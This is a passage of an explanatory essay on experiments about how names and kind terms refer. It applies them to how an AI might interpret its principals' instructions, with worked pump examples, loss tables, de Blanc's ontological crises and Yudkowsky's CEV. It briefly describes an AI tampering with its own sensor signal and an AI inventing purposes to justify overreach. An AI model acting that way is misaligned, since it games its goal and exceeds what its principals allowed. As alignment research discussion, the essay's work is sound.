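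According to meta-externalism, the same answers are opinions about a fact that does not depend on what the students think. A poll in which 70% of people said that whales are fish would not be evidence that whales are fish. Likewise, the 2004 results would show what students believe about reference, but they would be evidence about reference itself only if we had some reason to think that students are good at detecting it.

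But a philosopher who dismisses the surveys for this reason also has to explain why Kripke's judgment counts as evidence. If he says Kripke is an expert, he faces the difficulties Machery raised. If he relies on how speakers use names, he has to explain how that use reveals a fact that doesn't depend on their dispositions. So meta-externalism protects theories of reference from surveys, but it also weakens the main evidence for those theories.

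Kripke's concession that someone could privately decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem also fits meta-internalism better. The person's decision settles which theory is true of the name when he uses it. A meta-externalist might say he has created a new name that only sounds like the old one. But then speakers' decisions settle which name they are using, so their psychology still matters.

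### Could names refer differently for different people?

If a person's dispositions determine which theory of reference is true of the names she uses, and people's dispositions differ, then a name may refer in one way for her and in another for her neighbour. Mallon and colleagues examine a similar position, which they call referential pluralism. They call people who share judgments about a range of cases an intuition group. Pluralists hold that the correct theory for each group is the one that fits its members' judgments.

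This would make some disagreements disappear. An eliminativist may truly say that there are no beliefs while Lycan truly says that there are, just as someone in New York can truly say "It's noon" on the phone to someone in Paris, who truly says that it isn't.

Mallon and colleagues think that pluralism leads to absurd results. Two people on the phone can know that they are in different cities, but few of us know which intuition group we belong to. People who share a language and a culture give different answers, so we would have to test everyone separately, on many cases. Philosophers' stated views don't reliably show which group they belong to either, since many discovered that they agreed with Kripke only when he told them his stories. If we don't know our own groups, we can't tell whether we are disagreeing with each other or talking about different things.

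They also argue that this kind of variation casts doubt on the judgments themselves. People who disagree about whether a sentence is grammatical usually speak different languages or dialects, so their judgments are good evidence about grammar. But people who disagree about the Gödel case often speak the same dialect, so the variation may come from something other than reference, such as culture or philosophical commitments.

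Ichikawa and colleagues think the danger to communication is exaggerated. They imagine that "Gödel" refers to the logician through the name's history in some parts of Melbourne, and to whoever proved the theorem in others. Kevin doesn't know which part he is in when he sees a plaque that reads "Gödel lived here". He still understands it, because Gödel proved the theorem, so the name refers to him either way. Ichikawa and colleagues add that descriptivism already implies that speakers differ, since people who know different things attach different descriptions to a name.

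Machery and colleagues reply that different descriptions usually fit the same person. Napoleon, for example, both lost at Waterloo and won at Austerlitz. They accept that two ways of referring can pick out the same person, but argue that this doesn't help philosophers, who tend to debate the cases in which the theories give different answers.

That seems right about the debate over beliefs, but two people who have read the Gödel story and disagree about whom the name refers to can stop using the name and talk about the man who proved the theorem and the man who stole it. They will find that they agree on everything that happened. The eliminativist and Lycan can't do this so easily, because they have no other word for what they disagree about.

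There is also little evidence that people divide into stable groups. Some of Li's Chinese participants changed their answers when the story made a different character's point of view relevant, and Tobia and colleagues found that the setting affected what people called water. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, caution that it is far from clear which differences in how people apply natural kind terms would matter. A chemist and a child may disagree about whether the liquid in a glass is water only because the chemist knows what is in it. If the child would change her mind once she knew this too, they may use the word in the same way.

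A philosopher who needs a single theory could instead choose one to suit a particular purpose. *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference* criticises the other replies for not showing how to justify assuming a particular theory. It proposes a method associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better. This method doesn't require people to agree about Gödel. But it only settles how a philosopher will use the word "refer" from now on. The villagers want to know what their promise covered in 1750, and they can't learn that from a definition adopted later unless they have some reason to think it matches how they were using the word at the time.

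## Do words for valued things follow the same pattern?

Almost all the experiments so far have tested names and words for liquids, animals and tools. People also make promises and plans about things they value, such as art, friendship, health and fairness, and words for these things raise a new difficulty. Suppose a villager in 1750 left money for a yearly prize for the best artist in the village. Two centuries later, the most successful painter there does everything artists usually do, but he paints whatever sells and cares nothing for beauty or originality. The villager presumably wanted to reward artists because of what art is for, and this painter doesn't serve that purpose.

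### In a sense a scientist, but not truly one

In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts, which they called dual-character concepts, give people two ways of deciding what falls under them. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) set out the proposal in detail before disputing it in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* A person can count as a scientist because she has concrete features, such as running experiments, analysing data and writing papers, or because she serves the value behind those activities, the pursuit of empirical knowledge. Marie Curie meets both criteria, but other people meet only one.

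This looks like the belief in hidden natures, since in both cases something can have all the usual features and still not be the real thing. But people think a tiger's hidden nature causes its stripes, whereas running experiments is a means of gaining knowledge.

To test the proposal, Knobe and his colleagues told participants about George, who runs experiments for a company but doesn't care whether he finds the right answers. Participants rated how true it is that "there is a sense in which" George is a scientist, and how true it is that ultimately, if you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is "not truly" one. The researchers compared words like "scientist" with natural kind terms and with control words, which they expected to have only concrete criteria.

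| Type of word | Example | "In a sense" it applies | It does "not truly" apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-character | George the scientist, who doesn't care about the answers | Slight agreement | Slight agreement |
| Control | Laura the pharmacist, who cares only about her pay | Agreement | Disagreement |
| Natural kind | A striped animal with a donkey's DNA | Disagreement | Agreement |

Knobe and Newman later revised their view of kind words, when Tobia and colleagues found that people accept two senses of "water".

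In *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) repeated the 2013 experiments with samples four to five times as large and got the same average results. Participants found "a true artist" more natural than "a true cashier", but found "a good artist" and "a good cashier" about equally natural. For stories like George's, their ratings of the two sentences on a seven-point scale differed by 2.76 points for control words and by only 0.14 for dual-character words.

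In these stories, both teams used the ten clearest examples of each type. The dual-character words were "artist", "criminal", "mentor", "love", "friend", "comedian", "minister", "boyfriend", "theory" and "argument". The control words were "rustling", "welder", "catalog", "chair", "firefighter", "uncle", "cashier", "stroller", "obituary" and "second cousin". "Health" and "fairness" are not on either list or on the longer lists of 20 from which the researchers picked each ten.

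### Is "artist" a special kind of word?

Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts exist. They ran three studies, recruited 100 people for each, and excluded about a fifth for failing check questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

They first wrote new stories for control words. In one, Laura translates a book from a language she reads badly, and her table of contents gives wrong titles and page numbers. Across such stories, participants' agreement averaged 55 that the word applies in a sense and 62 that it does not truly apply. Control words can therefore produce the same pattern as "scientist".

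Next they wrote stories in which dual-character words did not produce the pattern. In one, Darryl is a soldier on deployment who has a poor sense of direction and picks fights with his comrades. Participants agreed that he is a soldier and disagreed that, ultimately, he is not a soldier. A defender of dual-character concepts can object that getting lost and quarrelling are irrelevant to the value that matters for "soldier", which might be courage or self-sacrifice. Phillips and Plunkett accept that this is possible, but complain that the theory gives no way to identify the right value.

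They therefore kept the 2013 stories for their last study and varied only the setting. In one story, Greg paints purely for money. Either artists gossiping in a café wonder whether he counts as an artist, or a firm of tax lawyers has to decide whether to send him to its specialist in artists' taxes. When the setting made the value relevant, average agreement was 54 that the word applies and 49 that it doesn't, compared with 59 and 42 when it did not. The shift is small, and the published chi-squared value of 4.29 corresponds to a probability of about 4%, although the paper reports less than 0.1%. Defenders can also accept the shift, because a word with two criteria could easily lead lawyers to use one and artists the other.

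The results for individual words are more damaging. With the original stories, participants treated the ten dual-character words very differently.

| Words | What participants mostly said |
|---|---|
| Comedian, mentor, argument, minister | The word does not apply |
| Criminal, artist, theory | The word applies |
| Love, boyfriend | In between |
| Friend | It applies in a sense, but not truly |

Only "friend" clearly fit the theory's prediction. The group's balanced average came largely from combining words people accepted with words they rejected.

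Phillips and Plunkett also report that individual participants agreed with both sentences 15% of the time for dual-character words and 22% of the time for control words. This comparison is less informative than it looks because it includes the new stories, which they wrote to remove the pattern from one group of words and produce it in the other.

### Rival accounts

Phillips and Plunkett suggest that a word brings many ideas to mind, and that people give most weight to those that matter in the conversation. Sometimes people may be arguing about how to use the word. An artist who says that Greg is no artist may be proposing that people reserve the word for those who care about their work. This explanation needs no special type of concept, but they offer it only as an outline. It does not yet predict the different results for "friend" and "artist".

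The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie thinks such words are polysemous, with a descriptive sense and a related sense that concerns an ideal. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, supports this view with evidence that French and Spanish mark the two senses differently. Kripke proposed this kind of test for ambiguity, and it provides stronger evidence than another survey of English speakers would.

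In *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition*, Del Pinal and Reuter (2017) propose another account, on which a true scientist or artist is someone committed to the idealised basic function of the role. They found that background information can affect which function people associate with a role, so two generations could agree that true artists serve the purpose of art but disagree about what that purpose is.

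The simplest test for these concepts also has problems. Bordonaba-Plou (2025) studied "good scientist" and "true scientist" in a collection of texts and found that both phrases can concern either the scientist's concrete features or the value. So "true" does not reliably pick out the value, contrary to what the 2013 researchers assumed. Phillips and Plunkett add that people often say "true" just to raise the standard or mark an unusual case.

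Liao, Meskin and Knobe (2020), in *Dual Character Art Concepts*, argue from three experiments that "art" also has a dual character. Mikalonytė and Kneer report on The Experimental Philosophy Blog that people sometimes call an object art even if nobody made it intentionally, and even if they don't consider its creator an artist. People may therefore use different rules for "art" and "artist".

### Finding the value behind a word

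Guo and colleagues show how easily researchers can choose the wrong value. They expected "man" and "woman" to work like "artist", because people say things like "real men don't cry". Participants found "a true man" and "a true woman" natural. But when they read about John, a father who cries easily, earns nothing and submits to his wife, they firmly rejected the claim that he is not truly a man. They responded the same way to Linda, a dominant mother who supports her family.

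Guo and colleagues then asked 385 people whether "true man" or "true woman" sounded natural and, if so, when they would say that someone was not a true man or a true woman. For men, 47% of the answers mentioned immoral conduct, such as abusing a partner, and only 14% mentioned breaking traditional gender norms. For women, 48% concerned identity, a mixed category that included being transgender and not being an adult, and 24% concerned immoral conduct.

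When the researchers described immoral acts to 303 new participants, the average agreement that the person was "not truly a man" was 4.76 out of 7, just above the midpoint. For women it was 2.98. The sentence began with "in this sense", which may have encouraged agreement, and calling an abuser "not truly a man" may be a way of condemning him. Still, Guo and colleagues found the value that mattered for "man" only after asking people what it was. Trustees of the village prize who guessed what the donor valued about artists could make the same kind of mistake.

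### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's thought experiment to moral words to attack Richard Boyd's causal theory. According to Boyd, a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to the liquid in the samples. So if human well-being guides our use of "good", "good" refers to what promotes well-being.

Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet almost exactly like Earth. On Earth, the property that guides people's use of "good" concerns the consequences of actions, while on Moral Twin Earth it concerns whether actions respect certain duties. People on both planets use "good" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, and to decide what to do. Suppose an Earthling says a kind lie was good and her twin says it wasn't. On Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties, so both statements can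 be true. Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers plainly disagree. They conclude that "good" has the same reference on both planets because it has the same role in guiding action.

The philosopher John Park gave ordinary people a simplified version of the story and asked whether the two speakers are talking about the same thing or different things. He reported the results in a blog post, Dance of Reason's *Moral Twin Earth* (2018). As far as he knew, nobody had run such an experiment on moral words before, and he was still trying to replicate it.

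| Participants | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 people in the United States | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| 102 people in Singapore | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 53 people with doctorates in philosophy | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Most ordinary participants in both countries gave the answer that Boyd's theory predicts, and the philosophers were evenly divided. The eight-point difference between the countries could easily be due to chance, so the study gives no sign of a gap like the one for Gödel stories, but it is only one study and has not been peer-reviewed.

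Park's question also tests only half of Horgan and Timmons's argument. They start from the judgment that the two speakers disagree and infer that the speakers' words share a referent, but Park asked only about the referent. One reader pointed out in the comments that people might see a real disagreement without inferring a shared referent, and those people could be right. If one person says "Let's tell him the truth" and another says "Let's not", they disagree about what to do, although neither has described anything. Park's question also uses the phrase "talking about", which made the Gödel question so hard to interpret.

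Other experiments bear on the disagreement indirectly. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) reports that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Such people may not think either planet is mistaken. *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (Hopster 2019) describes findings that opinions about moral objectivity vary between people and within the same person. But someone who denies objective moral truth can still think two people disagree about whether to tell a lie, so these results do not show how people would judge Moral Twin Earth.

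Park thinks that his results support pluralism, the view that different theories of reference are true of different people's moral words. Pluralism raises a problem for moral words that it does not raise for names. Two people who disagree about "Gödel" can drop the name and find that they agree on what happened. If the Earthling and her twin drop the word "good", they can agree that the lie makes someone happier and breaks a duty, but they will still disagree about whether to tell it.

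### Contested words with several uses

García-Carpintero (2025), in *Linguistic Ambiguity and Conceptual Engineering*, defends a different kind of pluralism, in which one person's word can have several legitimate senses. He starts from Putnam's remark that "water" refers to H2O in its "predominant sense" and can have other senses in other contexts. He applies this to gender terms, where many philosophers look for a single correct meaning or propose one for moral and political reasons. Deliberately revising a concept for a purpose is called conceptual engineering.

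García-Carpintero thinks people can use gender terms for groups recognised by outward features, for biological sexes, or for categories defined by social rules. Each has its uses. Researchers who want to know why professional women footballers seem to suffer more serious knee injuries than male players need the biological categories. Social categories can include people who can't be classified by outward features, and can be used for legal and practical decisions such as who may enter a sports competition. He argues against making sincere self-identification the only criterion, partly because one must first say what people identify themselves as. He recommends using judgment to decide which sense a particular debate requires.

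His argument is based on what the different senses are useful for, not on surveys of how people use the words. It works best when everyone agrees on the purpose, as in medical research. But two people arguing over who may enter a competition may disagree about what the competition is for, and so about which sense it requires. Knowing that a word has several senses does not settle their dispute, although it may show them what they disagree about.

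Some words for valued things may have no dominant sense. When Guo and colleagues gave people sentences without stories, people found "in one sense an artist, but ultimately not" and "in one sense not an artist, but ultimately one" about equally natural. The same was true when the sentences used other dual-character words.

### How far the findings on names extend

The percentages from Gödel stories are weak evidence of how people use words like "artist" or "friend". Those stories contrast a name's history with a description. The dual-character experiments instead compare concrete features with a value, and a descriptivist can include both in a description. Because they do not test what a word's history contributes, even a clear result would not support either Kripke or his opponents. Among these studies, only Park's tests a causal theory.

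Words for tools may be a better model than names. Toorman and Haukioja found that most people apply a tool word to a new device that serves the same purpose in a different way. If people think of art as having a purpose, they may likewise accept new kinds of art that the villager of 1750 could not have imagined. But people argue about the purpose of art, which is less definite than that of a magnetic instrument.

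The warning about method does carry over to valued words, because answers about them also depend on the wording and the setting, and an average can hide opposite verdicts. The trustees of the prize therefore can't decide about the fashionable painter just by asking villagers whether he is an artist. Most may say yes when the question is about his taxes, and fewer when it is about his work. The trustees need to know what the donor wanted the prize to encourage, and if the donor never said, they can't learn it from how people use "artist".

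## What could an AI infer about its principals' rule?

The trustees of the village prize have to apply an old wish in a world the donor never saw. An AI will have the same task whenever its picture of the world becomes more accurate than that of its principals, the people it acts for. They tell it to do something about water or gold or artists, and it has to work out what those words cover in the new picture. The principals may never have thought about the question. Experiments on names and words for kinds are some evidence of how they would answer, but an AI that inferred their wishes directly from the published percentages would often get them wrong.

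### A goal that outlasts its model

In AI research, an agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces its model, its goal may concern things that the new model leaves out. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an AI that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI switches from classical to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The AI then can't tell which states of the new model would achieve its goal.

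One option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build an AI to change the world, and an AI whose only goal is a certain signal may tamper with that signal. He prefers to translate the goal into the new model.

In his method, a goal is a utility function U, which gives every state of the old model a number for how desirable it is. Another function, φ, matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one and gives each match a probability. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states that it matches:

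U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, a program looks for the matching between the two models that gives the smallest total mismatch in their predictions. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, translates that prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and it also compares the sensor readings the two models predict.

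De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as one would expect.

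De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and accepts that it needs too much computing for large models. It is also a descriptive continuity rule, because φ depends only on how the states behave, not on their labels or the history of the goal. If an agent's sensors and actions can't distinguish H2O from XYZ, the method will match both with the old state "water". To follow the causal-historical rule, the agent would also need a record of which liquid its goal originally concerned.

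He ends by urging researchers to find out how people reinterpret their own values in such a crisis, since this might help anyone who wants an AI to serve those values. The Twin Earth experiments come close to that research, although they measure people's judgments about what a word applies to and seldom about what anyone would want.

### Values about things that may not exist

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the same difficulty between a person and an AI. People care about latent variables, which are things they infer but don't directly observe. For example, Wentworth wants people he will never meet to be happy, not just to seem happy to him. An AI can't reliably learn this by showing him pictures of possible worlds and recording which he prefers. If he ranks a world low only when he notices mass graves in its news reports, the AI may conclude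 that he prefers killings to stay out of the news. His behaviour won't reveal his concern either if nothing he does affects those people.

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model will contain no ghosts to make happy.

Ghosts are like a Jonah case in which no real man inspired the legend. The causal source view still supplies a referent, but a silly one. If draughts and creaking floorboards are the main source of what people believe about ghosts, the view implies that an AI meant to look after ghosts should look after draughts. So a rule that works fairly well for "Madagascar" can be useless for a value.

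Abram Demski, whose earlier posts suggested the problem's name, replied to Wentworth that how an AI should handle ghosts depends on the preferences of the person it serves, so nobody should impose a solution from outside. People have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist, and Demski thinks the AI should learn which ways of handling this they would endorse, which may differ from what they actually do. He also thinks the AI should take account of the person's beliefs, because someone who does not trust the AI's new picture of the world has no reason to trust plans that rely on it.

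### When a concept is sure to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another could express its concepts. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables. Both agents' variables must account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice can be certain that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

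- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, learning X1 gives no further information about X2, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. You can infer the temperature from any large part of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one part give no information about a distant part.

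In the proof, Bob can use X1 itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can compute Λ from X1 alone. The same holds for X2, which gives the redundancy condition. Conversely, if each observation alone reveals Λ, then Λ is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds with small errors, but they note that many pairs of observations have no such variable.

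This gives an AI some hope of expressing the villagers' concept of a clear, drinkable liquid, but it doesn't settle whether their word covers XYZ. Both liquids look and taste the same, so any concept the villagers could judge from a single cupful has the same value for both. Chemical tests would distinguish the liquids, but the villagers of 1750 had no expectations about chemical tests, and the theorem applies only to observations that both agents predict in the same way.

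*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation between ontologies as a linear function that turns one list of feature values into another. Suppose the AI's list contains the amount of H2O, h, and the amount of XYZ, x, while the villagers' list contains only an amount of water, w. The translation is w = h + x under the descriptive rule and w = h under the causal-historical rule. Both are linear, and as long as the villagers never meet any XYZ, x is 0 and both fit everything they say and do. Choosing between them under this definition requires knowing whether XYZ counts as water.

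Even if an AI observed the villagers closely enough to learn everything they expect to happen, it might still not know whether they would count the liquid in the spring as water. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by which an observer who knows an agent's goals can recover its model of the environment from its competent behaviour. For goals that chain together n smaller ones, the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the recovered model is expressed in latent variables, and it is an open question whether those are the agent's own.

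### Five rules for one instruction

Suppose the village puts an AI in charge of its pumps and tells it to keep the horse trough full of water. The villagers' ancestors first used the word "water" for the lake of H2O. For the past forty years, the village has drawn most of its supply from the spring of XYZ, and nobody knows that the liquids differ. The AI analyses both and discovers the difference. Pumping from the lake costs more.

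| Continuity rule | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the original object | Pumps from the lake | May spend money on a difference that nobody cares about |
| Follow whatever fills the role | Pumps from the spring | Depends on a correct list of what water is for |
| Follow the main present source | Pumps from the spring, and may stop counting the lake | No agreed point at which a word's reference has moved |
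| Keep both readings open | Pumps from the lake and preserves access to the spring | Costs more, and is impossible if the readings conflict |
| Ask | Explains the difference and waits | Takes time, and the answer may depend on the wording |

Keeping both readings open applies Hartry Field's rule for confused names. The lake's liquid is water by both its history and its role, so the AI follows the instruction on either reading if it uses the lake. The experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* support this choice, because ordinary speakers gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and the lake's liquid matches water in both.

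This stops working if, after forty years of use, the word refers only to XYZ. The lake's liquid would then not count, and only a second trough could satisfy every reading. It also stops working if the lake dries up or the village can afford to repair only one pump, in which case the AI has to guess or ask.

### What a guess is worth

Let p be the probability that the villagers want the AI to follow the original object. Let a be the loss if it wrongly follows the original object, and b the loss if it wrongly follows the role. The expected loss is (1 − p) × a for following the original object and p × b for following the role. If the two errors are equally bad, the AI should follow the more likely rule.

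One possible value for p is 58%, the share of Western answers that were causal-historical in the studies that van Dongen and colleagues pooled. An AI that follows the original object would then be right 58% of the time and lose 42% of the stake on average, so asking is better whenever it would lose less than that. The AI should switch its guess when a is more than 0.58 ÷ 0.42 = 1.38 times b. The table gives the same calculation for 35% and 77%, the ends of their prediction interval for the next study.

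| Value of p | Better guess if errors are equal | How often it is right | Asking pays if it costs less than | Follow the original object only while a is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Role | 65% | 35% of the stake | 0.54 × b |
| 58% | Original object | 58% | 42% of the stake | 1.38 × b |
| 77% | Original object | 77% | 23% of the stake | 3.35 × b |

The two errors will seldom be equally bad. If the lake has dried up, an AI that follows the original object leaves the trough empty. If leaving horses thirsty is ten times as bad as giving them XYZ when their owners wanted H2O, the AI should fill the trough from the spring at any of the three values of p, since ten is more than 3.35. If the lake is full and its water costs only a little more to pump, a is small and the AI should use the lake, again at any of the three values, so a better survey would not change either decision.

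The calculation also assumes that asking always reveals the right rule. If a villager's answer matches her rule only nine times in ten, asking leaves an average loss of 10% of the stake. Asking is then worthwhile only if its burden is less than 32% of the stake at 58%, or less than 13% at 77%.

### Adopting the majority's rule

The weakest step is treating 58% as the probability that a villager holds the causal-historical rule. The figure is the share of causal-historical answers to certain stories, mostly about names. Toorman and Haukioja's tool stories and Ziółkowski's rewordings suggest that people can give such an answer without holding the rule.

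The same 58% could also come from very different populations. If everyone has a rule but answers against it 13% of the time, which the 2004 scores allow, about 61% of people hold the causal-historical rule. If instead 14 of every 31 people guess, which those scores also allow, only about 35% hold it, 19% hold the descriptive rule, and the rest have no rule for the AI to discover.

It is also unclear whose majority should count. Given the East–West gap on Gödel stories, an AI that served people in both places would need two rules or would overrule one group. Adopting the majority's rule also means that the errors affect the same people every time. If one system serves a million principals and 42% of them really want the other rule, it will act against the wishes of the same 420,000 people whenever the two rules conflict.

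### Learning each principal's own rule

An AI that works for someone over a long time might learn her rule instead. That makes most sense if a group gives mixed answers because its members hold different rules, one of the two possibilities Li and colleagues considered. The table shows how sure the AI could be that a person holds the causal-historical rule if she gives causal-historical answers to test cases.

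| Explanation of the 58% | No answers yet | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a rule and slips 13% of the time | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 14 in 31 guess, and the others never slip | 35% | 61% | 76% |

If many people guess, the AI needs four matching answers to become more than 90% sure. It would have to ask for them, because the two readings nearly always agree in ordinary conversation. The calculation also assumes that each person's answers to different test cases are independent. A person who always sides with the narrator, or always takes the character's point of view, would look as if she had a firm rule about reference.

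Even if an AI correctly infers the rule a person uses for one word, that person may not use the same rule for others. Someone who traces "Gödel" back to the man who first had the name may not care where the liquid in a trough comes from. When an instruction comes from a whole village, an AI that knew every villager's rule would still have to decide what to do when the rules differ.

### Letting the purpose decide

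An AI could also choose a rule for each instruction based on its context and purpose, instead of looking for one rule per person. If the trough is for thirsty horses and XYZ quenches thirst, the AI can use the spring without deciding whether XYZ is water. If a chemist in the same village asks for a flask of water, the AI should bring H2O.

Some of the evidence favours this approach. In the detective experiment by Domaneschi and colleagues, participants had to act on a request, and its purpose strongly affected whom they looked for. The setting had only a small effect when Tobia and colleagues asked whether the word "water" applied, but their participants only had to classify the liquid. An AI that has to fill a trough is more like the detective, because it also has to act.

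But instructions often come without a stated purpose, and it is easy to infer the wrong one. Guo and colleagues misjudged which values people associate with "man" until they asked them. The villagers' ancestors may have made their promise so that the horses would have water, and perhaps also to honour the lake that had kept the village alive. An AI that is free to supply purposes can also justify almost anything, such as replacing the trough with a device it expects to be better for horses. The purpose helps the AI choose between readings of "water", but the words must still limit what it may do to serve that purpose.

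### Asking a language model instead

It might be easier to predict the principals' answers with a language model than to ask them. Published tests of language models on Gödel or Twin Earth stories are hard to find. The nearest thing is *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, which lists models' answers to a questionnaire for professional philosophers. One model replied that names refer directly rather than through descriptions. That reply is an opinion about a theory, and Martí warned against confusing such opinions with the use of names. It may also just reflect the philosophy in the model's training data.

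*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models that are now old. Their ratings matched people's on 30 moral scenarios that probably resembled text in their training data, but differed when the scenarios were reworded. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two campaigns alike. People also objected to traps for stray cats but not to traps for rats, while the models objected to both. Newer models may do better, but this kind of failure would matter a great deal here, because small changes of wording have large effects on people's answers to Gödel stories. A model could give the usual answers to the famous story and miss how its principals would respond to a new one.

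Simulated people can also match a real group on average without matching its members. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) used a language model to play more than 500 physicists and philosophers and answer questions about science. The simulated group's average views were close to the real group's, but the simulated people leaned less towards scientific realism and were more coherent. An AI relying on such simulations could therefore overestimate how consistent its principals are. The paper adds that language models mostly reflect the views in their training data, so they may be slow to pick up a change of opinion.

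Another preprint, *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions*, defends a different use of language models. People misunderstand stories and respond to irrelevant details, so a model that avoided these mistakes might give better answers. The preprint tests this on free will, with mixed results. But an AI that acts for the villagers needs to know what they want, so a model's better answer would help only if the villagers would accept it as a correction.

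The AI may not need to infer anything to use the villagers' word correctly. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer because of their history. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits Peano with Gödel's proof. By the causal-historical theory, Luke is still talking about Peano when he repeats it. A language model trained on the same sentence may belong to the same community of speakers, in which case its word refers to Peano too. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen also assume the kind of theory that the experiments call into question. Even if they are right, their argument would not help the AI choose a pump, because an AI could refer to water without knowing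 whether XYZ is water, just as Luke refers to Peano without knowing who Peano was.

### The rule people use and the rule they would endorse

Knowing exactly what someone's words refer to may not be enough to help them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. On any theory of reference, "box A" refers to box A, but Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, to take box A, from his volition, to take box B. He proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", among other conditions.

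The continuity rule a person uses may also differ from the one she would endorse. The man in Archimedes' time who wanted a gold ring may have applied the word "gold" to any heavy, yellow metal that passed the tests, but he might still have wanted real gold if told that his ring was made of something else. Conversely, a villager might insist that XYZ isn't water but be happy for the horses to drink it. Even if a speaker's dispositions settle which theory of reference is true of her words, as meta-internalists hold, they don't settle which rule she wants an AI to apply to her instructions.

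Researchers who study how names refer try to collect judgments made without reflection. An AI also needs its principal's considered opinion, because that is what she will stand by once she knows the facts. Few of the experiments measured considered opinions. Most recorded a first answer without telling participants what would follow from each rule or inviting them to change their minds.

Yudkowsky also gives an example of someone who keeps a value after learning that its object doesn't exist. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He later learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be rid of hatred grows stronger. Neither a causal-historical nor a descriptive rule gives this result, because there was never an original being and nothing fits the description. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of what people usually do, but it shows that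 an AI serving someone who cared about ghosts would need to find out which part of that value mattered to them.

The further an AI extrapolates, the less reason anyone has to trust it. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if a person would readily agree after hearing the explanation, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible. He thinks that in everyday life a helpful person should stop where a friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Box B is a short distance away, and telling the villagers about the two liquids and letting them choose probably is too.

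For a group, Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Surveys of reference usually record which answer people chose, not how much they cared, so an AI could not apply this principle to the 58%. He also wants preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. A few villagers who object to draining the lake might then be enough to stop it, even if most would be content with the spring. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and people's values may never converge as the proposal requires. The essay allows for this by saying that if people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI must not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call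 a programmer, or shut down safely.

The wording of the AI's question also matters. "Is the liquid in the spring water?" is open to the same confusions as the Gödel experiments, because a villager may answer from what her ancestors knew, from a chemistry lesson, or from what she thinks the AI means. The AI could instead explain that the spring contains a different substance that is safe for horses, and ask whether to fill the trough from it. The villagers can answer that without having a view about reference.

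The people who made the promise in 1750 can't answer. The AI can ask their descendants whether they still want to keep it and what they would count as keeping it, but the descendants would be making their own decision, which might not match what their ancestors meant.
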